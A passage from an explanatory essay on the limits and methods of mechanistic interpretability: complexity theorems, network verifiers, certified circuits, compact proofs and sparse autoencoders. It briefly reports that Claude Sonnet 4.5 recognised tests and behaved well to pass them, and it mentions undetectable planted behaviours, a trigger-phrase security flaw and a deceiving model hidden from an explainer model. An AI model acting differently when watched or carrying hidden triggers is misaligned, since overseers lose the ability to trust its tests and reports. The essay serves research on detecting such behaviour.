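| Find a small set whose activations, copied into runs on other inputs, carry the output over | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a small set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
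| Decide whether the output survives the loss of any *k* neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential | P | open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | P | open |

An "NP-hard" problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The first task stays hard even if the number of layers, the number of inputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small.

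Approximation doesn't help much either. For the first four tasks, Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximate answer, such as a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of neurons, or an answer that is correct with high probability. Under the usual assumptions, no fast program can produce any of these. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), reached a similar conclusion. It was aimed at cognitive scientists who hoped that fully observable networks would give them a shortcut to theories of the mind.

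One of the tractable tasks is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a circuit with one neuron known to be essential. A program can do this by binary search. It lists the neurons and switches them off from the end of the list. The whole network gives the right output, so if the empty one doesn't, there must be a point in the list where switching off one more neuron breaks the output. The program first tests the network with the second half of the list switched off, then keeps halving the stretch that contains such a point. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. However, all the other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous, and the circuit may contain most of the network.

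Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains some mixed results in practice. An automated method published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023 removes components one at a time when doing so hardly changes the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The gap between the two columns may also explain why some circuits match a network on test examples but fail on other inputs, since finding a circuit that works on known examples is easier than finding one that works on every input.

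### What the theorems leave open

A hardness theorem rules out a fast program that works for every network, but one may still exist for the networks that people actually train. Programs called SAT solvers regularly solve large instances of the best-known NP-complete problem, deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete tasks in the left column translate efficiently into this problem, so circuit researchers could use these solvers. If a widely held belief about these classes is true, the global version of the first task has no such efficient translation.

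Training might also produce networks whose structure makes them easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle, but think the evidence so far is against it, since present methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. That evidence is hard to interpret because the fault could lie in the methods, whose designers didn't know what structure to look for.

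Simas's preprint *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) gives an example in which known structure makes a hard question manageable. Deciding whether a system can do without one of its inputs is coNP-complete when the system is described by a compact logic circuit. Simas examined a program that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to recover all the program's decisions. On all 4.3 billion possible inputs, 15 were necessary. The program has the structure of a decision tree, so each leaf covers a box of inputs with the same prediction, and an auditor can compare the boxes without running the inputs. If two boxes with different predictions overlap on every remaining block, the missing blocks were needed. A computer could have run all 4.3 billion inputs, so the method would matter more for larger systems. With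 a trained network, someone would first have to discover such structure, which Simas counts as additional work.

Nobody can rely on such structure if the person who trained the network had a reason to hide something. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, that person can plant some kinds of behaviour that no feasible inspection of the network will find.

Most of the theorems are about the smallest reason or circuit, but an exact explanation doesn't have to be the smallest. An analyst can start with all the features of an input and try removing them one at a time, restoring any feature whose removal leaves the rest insufficient. For 100 features, this takes 100 checks, whereas a search for the smallest reason might have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. The result is a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, although a different, smaller one may exist. Each check on a network is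 still coNP-complete, so whether this method is practical depends largely on how large a network existing programs can check.

### Proving what a network does over a range of inputs

Programs that make such checks are called neural network verifiers. The user gives the verifier a network, a range of inputs and an exact description of an unsafe output. The verifier tries to find an input in the range that produces an unsafe output, or to prove that none exists.

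Suppose a verifier has to prove that the output of the three-neuron network never exceeds 1 when both inputs are above 0 and no greater than 1. It starts with rough bounds. Each neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1, so the output *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 2*a*₃ can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem on *a*₃, the only neuron that is on for some of these inputs and off for others. When it is off, the output is *x* + *y*, which is at most 1. When it is on, the output is 2 − *x* − *y*, which is less than 1, so checking two cases proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. In a larger network, each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases. The method therefore works well only if the bounds are tight enough to show early on whether most neurons are on or off, or to prove the claim for whole groups of cases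 at once.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, credit a 2017 paper by Katz and others with showing that verifiers can solve the problem exactly for ReLU networks. The ACAS Xu networks come from that period. According to Kaulen and colleagues, researchers at first needed between a few seconds and several days to check one property of one network, and some runs never finished. The 2025 competition gave each tool 116 seconds.

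Eight teams submitted tools to that competition, and one withdrew. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first. It computes bounds quickly on graphics chips and splits the problem into cases. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

The networks in the 25 sets of test problems ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier. The tasks for it ranged from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 colour values. Several other large networks had very few inputs, including one with up to 68 million parameters and only five inputs. A tool scored nothing if it ran out of time, so a network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool proved something about it.

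The competition's two dedicated vision transformers were much smaller, with two and three layers, three attention heads each and at most 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them and kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The two models classify about 60 percent of small photographs correctly. A language model with 70 billion weights is about 900,000 times larger.

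The competition covered language only indirectly. In the benchmark safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. One version is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Verifiers try to prove that this small network gives the same answer as long as each number stays within a set range, where the ranges cover various rewordings of a sentence. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

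Verifiers can also have bugs, so the VNN-COMP organisers included networks with hidden counterexamples. If a tool claims to have proved the property for one of these networks, the tool is probably faulty. One entrant, SobolBox, searches by sampling and may report that a property holds without having proved it. Another, NNV, has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

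### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find circuits inside networks. Their method places a copy of the proposed circuit next to the full network and feeds both the same input. The copy holds all activations outside the circuit at a constant, such as zero. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in a small neighbourhood of the given examples. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal that the verifier can certify.

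A toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows that the result depends on what "minimal" means. A network has two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components, and it outputs 1 if an odd number of the components output 1. One component computes *x*₂, two compute *x*₁, two compute whether exactly one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 1, and one always outputs 0. Each pair of duplicates cancels, so the network always outputs *x*₂.

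The first five components form a quasi-minimal circuit, because removing the first would break it, although other parts are redundant. The first three form a smaller circuit that breaks if any single component is removed, but still works if both copies of *x*₁ are removed together. The second and fourth components also give *x*₂, and removing either or both would break that circuit. The smallest circuit is the first component alone.

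These circuits match the network exactly, yet they suggest different accounts of how it works. The pair includes a detour through *x*₁ that is absent from the single-component circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, their one-at-a-time search avoids the kind of hidden redundancy found in the three-component circuit. They also show how to guarantee this condition by certifying the circuit against a suitable range of activations in the rest of the network. To find the smallest possible circuit, they use a slower method that looks for small groups of components whose removal breaks the circuit, then finds the smallest set that includes at least one member of every group.

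They tested the approach on four image networks of the kind used in the verification competition. The tasks were small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and camera images for steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). For comparison, they ran the same search with ordinary sampling, which tests a circuit on individual inputs. "Robust" gives the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood:

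| Task | Sampling: time | Sampling: size | Sampling: robust | Proof: time | Proof: size | Proof: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 | 100% |

The sizes are average numbers of neurons for MNIST and of convolutional filters (groups of neurons that share weights) for the other tasks. The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but finding them took thousands of times longer. In another test, Hadad and colleagues let the activations outside the circuit vary over a continuous range. All of the certified circuits remained accurate, compared with between 33 and 63 percent of those found with the usual constant values. The slowest of these certified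 searches took about 90 minutes per circuit.

The experiment is good evidence that exact results about particular trained networks are possible despite the hardness theorems. But the guarantee covers only inputs close to the chosen images, and it allows a small difference in the outputs. The certified list of 19 filters identifies which parts are enough for the output without explaining what any of them does. By the standards for a faithful and complete explanation, the list is a reliable starting point for explaining the network's behavior near those images.

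Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models, which limits their method too. Researchers who look for circuits in language models accept weaker evidence so that they can study larger models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) fitted a sparse linear model to activations recorded from language models of up to 9 billion parameters. On a benchmark with known circuits, this matched the accuracy of slower methods. But the linear model only approximates the network's calculations, and Yin and colleagues present the result as a map of the strongest dependencies, without a guarantee that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.

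## Whether a complete explanation could be short enough to understand

Even if a company had unlimited computing power and could find the smallest circuit behind every output, people might still be unable to follow the results. Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay in AI Frontiers is mainly about this difficulty, which comes from the limits of the reader.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an explanation of an advanced model could fit in a person's short-term memory. The model's weights fill terabytes, while short-term memory holds perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte of text, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built something far smaller to do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple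 rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

Skeptics of full transparency accept that a list of a model's core features could be much shorter than the model. But they argue that a short explanation would leave out the edge cases, the many unusual inputs that no simple rule handles correctly. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with these inputs, and they are often where the risks arise. A short explanation would therefore be least reliable for the inputs that safety engineers especially need to understand.

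The weakest part of the argument is its demand that the explanation fit in a single paragraph. Programmers understand web browsers without keeping the source code in short-term memory. The hypothetical explanation of the bank's model was 40,000 pages long, or about 120 megabytes of text. The model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so the explanation is roughly 1,200 times shorter, and one person could read it in about eight months of full-time work. The claim about edge cases is harder to answer because it applies to any explanation much shorter than the model.

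### What can be shortened

A multiplication table for the whole numbers up to a million has a trillion entries, but one line of instructions can replace it. No such rule can replace a phone book with a million arbitrary numbers, so any much shorter version leaves some numbers out. A language model has to store both general rules and arbitrary facts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that natural laws make the world compressible, just as one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings. Training data reflect this structure, and a model can handle new inputs only to the extent that it has learned the structure. Models trained on randomised data may memorise their examples but never learn to generalise.

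Even the arbitrary facts need not make a model incomprehensible. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) compares a large network to a database, which people can understand despite its many entries because they know how it is organised. An explanation could say that a block of weights stores phone numbers and describe how the network looks one up. Engineers couldn't build a smaller replacement from that description without the numbers, so a short explanation doesn't imply that the large model was unnecessary. But a complete explanation would have to include the numbers in a very long appendix, because they affect the output.

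In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the company's co-founder Chris Olah also discusses how long a complete explanation might be. One method had found 13 million features in a version of Anthropic's model Claude. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that researchers take to stand for one concept. Some of these features stood for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also contained information about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred of these. Olah concluded that Claude must have at least a hundred times more features, most of them very rare in the data. Without a breakthrough, researchers may never be able to detect features below some level of rarity. He compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers know only by its influence.

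Amodei later reported more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If each of a billion features had a ten-word label, a person reading without a break would need about 76 years to read them all. She would then know what each feature stands for but not how the features interact.

Olah considers rare features less important because they are uncommon. This is surely right for a feature that represents a coffee shop, but a feature that made a coding assistant insert a security flaw after one odd phrase would be just as rare but still important. Researchers can't tell which undetected features are harmless, and Olah leaves open whether much more efficient methods could detect them.

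### Weather, organisms and networks

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a broader reason for doubting that anyone can explain a network from its parts. They regard large networks as complex systems, in which a huge number of components, joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections, produce behaviour that a few of them alone would not show. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain an action neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own simple choices, such as why they parked in one space rather than the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a model often behaves much as before when researchers remove entire layers, so they think the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

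Dean Ball makes a related argument in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, using the scientist Stephen Wolfram's concept of computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict what it will do without carrying out as much computation as the system itself. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse without following the moon minute by minute, but an irreducible system allows no such shortcut. Wolfram suspects that machine learning succeeds because it uses irreducible processes, and he expects no "global human-level explanation" of how a trained network works. Ball infers that making a network more interpretable may require making it less powerful, although he expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable.

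Wolfram's claim about trained networks is a conjecture, and it concerns prediction more than understanding. A program that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1, is easy to understand, even if the only way to find out how long it runs is to run it. Similarly, a person could understand every mechanism in a network and still have to run it to learn its output.

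The comparison with weather is also imperfect. Physicists can ignore individual gas molecules because they are interchangeable and their effects average out, but a network's weights are not interchangeable, and a single word in a prompt can change the answer. Researchers can also read every activation exactly, while meteorologists cannot measure the air that completely. Biology is a better comparison, but biologists study cells and molecules as well as whole organisms. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) names systems biology and neuroscience among the fields that the approach draws on.

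Olah argues that a science of the small parts can show where a higher-level theory stops working. For example, the ideal gas law is very accurate until the gas condenses into a liquid, and only a finer-grained theory predicts that exception. He also warns that researchers who start from a high-level guess can easily find false support for it. Someone looking for a "dog head" concept in an image classifier may train a simple detector on one layer's activations and find that it works. But that layer may represent only snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well, and the network combines them in a later layer.

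Hendrycks and Hiscott propose studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. A description of these patterns can be useful without being complete, just as a weather forecast can. The weather analogy is therefore a stronger argument for giving up on a complete explanation than for giving up on mechanisms.

### Reading one part at a time

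Olah hopes that explanations of networks can have layers, like a national map that leaves out most streets but can be used with more detailed maps of each town. He points to families of features that differ in one or two respects. For example, some language models appear to have neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such neurons for 5,000 words in each of 20 languages, one sentence and two lists would describe all 100,000. Most of Olah's examples come from image classifiers, however, because so many concepts share neurons in language models that any larger structure is hard to see. He calls the whole vision "extremely speculative".

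With an explanation like this, a person with one question would need only the relevant part. A loan officer asking why the model rejected an applicant could skip the sections about poetry. But a commenter under Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) objects that a perfect answer to even one question involves the whole model, because it requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere makes the answer wrong. Suppose a regulator asks whether the loan model ever uses an applicant's postcode. Another part of the model might infer the postcode from the name of a school, so finding the part that usually handles addresses isn't enough to answer "no".

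The commenter adds that two known effects make this difficult in practice as well as in theory. In self-repair, other components take over when researchers disable one, so the disabled component looks less important than it is. Negative heads are attention heads that reduce the likelihood of the answer the model's other components support. Either effect can mislead someone who examines only one part. So selective reading works well for finding a cause but much less well for ruling out others.

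### The assumption that optimists need

These replies all assume that people can grasp the concepts inside a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They compare the set of concepts a machine uses with the set humans understand. People could learn many of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort and a good explanation. The problem would be "alien concepts", which affect the machine's behaviour but which no human could ever understand.

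Under the strong version of the principle, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". Under the weak version, they can understand most of it. Both versions assume that people have as much time, memory and computer help as they need. The idea resembles a result in computer science, that a simple general-purpose computer can imitate any other computer given enough time and storage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that minds above some threshold may similarly be able to understand one another's explanations.

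They don't argue that either version is true, and they leave it to others to define the complexity class, which must be done before the principle can be tested. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability would meet insurmountable obstacles if the weak version were false. Full transparency needs something close to the strong version, because the "most" in the weak version could leave out the dangerous edge cases. Even the strong version implies only that an explanation exists, and the hardness theorems give no assurance that anyone could find it.

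### When another network does the reading

AI systems could do the reading that would take a person 76 years. According to Amodei, Anthropic already uses a model to label features, and he hopes to automate the search for circuits too. Olah thinks this approach may be very important because it could let interpretability improve as fast as AI does. He would still prefer explanations that people can work out for themselves, partly for reasons of trust.

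Suppose a bank uses model A to explain model B. A regulator needs a reason to trust A's explanation, and using model C to explain A raises the same problem with C. A may also share B's faults if the same company trained both on similar data. If A has learned to overlook the kind of deception B engages in, its report will be falsely reassuring. Olah notes that many ways around the problem would make interpretability more likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods. As a compromise, he suggests that AI could speed up the research while people verify the important parts.

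Researchers could also test the explanation without trusting whoever wrote it. Gao proposes replacing some of the network's activations with the values that an explanation predicts and checking whether the network still performs as well. Such a test covers only the inputs that researchers try, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all possible inputs. A simple program can check the proof even if an untrustworthy AI system found it. The regulator would then have to trust the checking program and understand what the proof establishes, but she wouldn't have to trust model A.

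### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to turn explanations of a very simple transformer into proofs. The transformer is trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average these gave the right answer for 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

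The researchers first worked out how the networks do this. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. With the input 12, 40, 39, 7, the head puts about 77 percent of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, so 40 gets the highest score.

They then used this explanation to prove how accurate the networks are. Each proof includes a program *C* that takes a model's weights *M* and computes a number *b*, along with a mathematical argument that *b* is never too high:

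*b* = *C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy of *M* over all possible inputs

The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations that *C* performs. A proof that does nothing can guarantee an accuracy of zero. The longest one runs the network on every input and gets the exact figure. Gross and colleagues built 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | What it uses | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy proved |
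|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's interior | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that small numbers get little attention | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention | Also, that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank attention with a cruder error bound | The same | 2²² | 2¹² | 28.4% |

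The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the amount that the researchers could prove changes.

The cubic proof saves work by testing a much smaller set of simpler sequences instead of every input. For the input 12, 40, 39, 7, it considers sequences that contain 40, end in 7 and have at most one other number from the original, such as 40, 12, 12, 7 and 40, 39, 39, 7. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this design is right on all of these, it is right on the original. The proof also assumes the least favourable order instead of testing every order. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

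To shorten the proofs further, the researchers handle parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each, which can give a very poor bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, *y* and −*y* + *z*, where *y* lies between 0 and 10 and *z* between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum equals *z*, so it is never below −0.1. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10.1, a total of −10.1, because *y* is taken to be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. Someone who knows that the second part depends almost entirely on *y* can move −*y* into the first part, where it cancels, and recover the correct bound. A similar trick raised the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof could guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent, but using it requires understanding what each part varies with.

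The unexplained dimensions in the table measure this understanding by counting the numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. A brute-force proof uses no such assumptions, so it needs 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. Proofs that use more of the explanation leave fewer numbers to fill in and are generally shorter. Among proofs of the same length that rely on a simplified picture of attention, the bounds are better for networks that fit the picture more closely. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the bound to grade how faithful an explanation is, although they describe the evidence as preliminary.

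### Why small errors add up

"Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a good explanation of these networks. The preference for larger numbers is the strongest pattern in the table of attention scores, about 620 times as strong as the next. But proofs that use the whole explanation reach only about 70 percent, because the networks also contain many small effects the explanation leaves out.

Suppose 100 unexplained effects each add or subtract 0.01 from a score. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total usually stays below 0.2. If they all have the same sign, the total is 1. A network whose correct answer leads by 0.5 will almost always be right, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show that it never happens.

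Gross and colleagues met this problem when they tried to shorten the calculation of the attention scores, which the network computes by multiplying four tables of numbers. Replacing the finished product with its strongest pattern causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each table before multiplying and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee. They knew no way to rule out the worst case except to multiply the tables in full, which was the work they were trying to avoid. They speculate that there is often no short, humanly understandable explanation for why small errors don't grow from layer to layer. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

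The result supports both sides. A regularity in the weights allowed a proof millions of times shorter than brute force, which would be impossible if trained weights had no pattern. But even in a network with 8,300 weights, researchers who could explain nearly all the behaviour in one sentence couldn't find a short proof that covered the rest. This illustrates the compression argument's point about edge cases in a setting where anyone can measure the loss. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

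They repeated the work on 604 more models that find the largest number in lists of different lengths. Later work has developed the method, but not for models close to commercial size. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists follow-ups by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and recommends compact proofs as a way to judge explanations that researchers obtained by other methods. A January 2026 post titled *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* indicates the scale at which people still attempt complete explanations.

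### Who still wants a complete explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped complete reverse-engineering as its goal in 2025. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes near-complete explanations as "far out of reach", though the team can't rule out that more time and investment would achieve them. It now prefers problems that bear directly on safety and measures progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for a larger goal.

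The team's leading example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They could do this without explaining the rest of the model. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a simple method had worked better than complex ones.

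Nanda, who runs the team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda later came to think that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should be enough to "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps. This is a reasonable aim for problems that show up often, but it gives much less protection against a concept that matters once in ten million prompts.

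Hendrycks and Hiscott consider the change overdue because they see the returns from interpretability so far as "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes a similar criticism with examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to find a better classifier, and later discoveries about attention heads led to better designs for other language models. All these gains came from partial explanations, so they support DeepMind's pragmatic approach at least as well as the more ambitious one.

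Amodei has kept the ambition, but the target he describes falls short of a complete explanation. His "MRI for AI" would be a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. A model could pass it even if researchers had not examined most of its billion concepts. In 2023, Olah described a more demanding aim. He suggested that researchers with a complete set of features might be able to go through them all and support a claim such as "a model will never lie", though he gave this plan a significant chance of failing.

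Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and was giving his personal opinion, still wants to understand networks fully. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also expects that knowing why a safety method works will remain useful when future systems differ from today's. He plans to start with small models trained to have simple circuits, work up to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and apply what researchers learn to GPT-2. On the strictest measures he knows of, every existing method scores exactly zero. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the payoff is large enough to justify the attempt.

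## Translating activations into features and circuits

Gao hopes to train models whose circuits are simple from the start. Researchers in the main programme since 2023 have instead worked on ordinary models. They leave a model's weights unchanged and train a second network to translate the model's activations into terms people can read.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Another example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher who sees a polysemantic neuron become active can't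 tell from its activity alone which of these things is present.

Bricken and colleagues suspect that superposition is one cause. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Features would then be directions in the space of possible activations. Some researchers think the hypothesis misreads the evidence.

Suppose a network has only two activations in which to store three features. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

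*d*₁ = (1, 0)

*d*₂ = (−½, √3/2)

*d*₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

A later layer measures a feature by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction and adding up the products. If every feature that is present has a strength of 1, the layer gets these readings:

| Features present | Activations | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
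| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the readings for the other two are −½ instead of 0. A threshold at zero, such as ReLU, removes both false readings. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the reading for each is ½ instead of 1, and a threshold can't correct that. A layer that uses only the reading for feature 1 can't distinguish between feature 1 being fully present beside another feature and being half present alone.

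The scheme still works well if the features are rare. If each one appears independently on 1 percent of inputs, two or more appear together on only about 1 percent of the inputs that contain any of them. Features also interfere with each other much less in large networks, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many directions that are almost perpendicular.

However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text is in one of four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only in situation A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on in both A and B, the network always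 guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The researchers also trained real models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still hard to interpret.

### A dictionary of features

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This second network takes the activations *x* from one point in the model, rewrites them as a few active features from a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activations from those features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used these equations:

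*f*ᵢ(*x*) = φ(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The encoder computes how active each feature *i* is, using the weights *e*ᵢ, a constant *b*ᵢ and the ReLU function φ. The decoder scales each direction *d*ᵢ by its feature's activation, then adds the results and a constant *c* to get the reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to reduce the average loss over a very large number of recorded activations.

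The expression ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the reconstruction error. If the loss contained nothing else, the autoencoder could use most of its dictionary at once and give a perfect but unreadable copy. The rest of the formula therefore penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is also multiplied by ‖*d*ᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction. Without this factor, the autoencoder could halve every feature activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

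The loss doesn't measure what a feature means, so researchers, or another language model, label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. A low loss also doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the features the network uses. In the example with three features, suppose that 1 and 2 often occur together. Rebuilding (½, √3/2) from *d*₁ and *d*₂ adds 2λ to the loss, because both features need an activation of 1. A single dictionary entry that points at (½, √3/2) rebuilds it just as exactly and adds only λ. Training will tend to add this entry if the pair is common enough, and a researcher may then give a sensible label to a feature that the network doesn't have.

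Finding the sparsest exact rewriting is also NP-hard. Bricken and colleagues preferred the low-compute approximation, partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself cannot use. They applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail.

Templeton and colleagues then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features for a single point halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. But 65 percent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million in use. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features for this model seems to include the unused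 ones.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers could measure how often a concept was present when its feature was active, but had much more trouble measuring how reliably the feature became active when the concept was present. Anyone who wants to use a "deception" feature as an alarm needs both measurements, because a feature that is active only when deception is present may still miss most cases of it.

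### From features to steps

A dictionary lists what the activations represent at one point, but not how one feature leads to another. For that, researchers train a transcoder, which imitates a computation. It takes the input of an MLP, the half of a layer that contains the neurons, and predicts the MLP's output using sparse features. In Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature takes its input from the stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

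*a*(ℓ) = ψ(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *D*(*k*→ℓ) *a*(*k*), summed over layers *k* = 1 to ℓ

Here *x*(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, *a*(ℓ) the feature activations, and *ŷ*(ℓ) the predicted MLP output. *E* and *D* are tables of weights, and ψ leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, but this penalty levels off for strong activations, so it comes closer to counting the active features.

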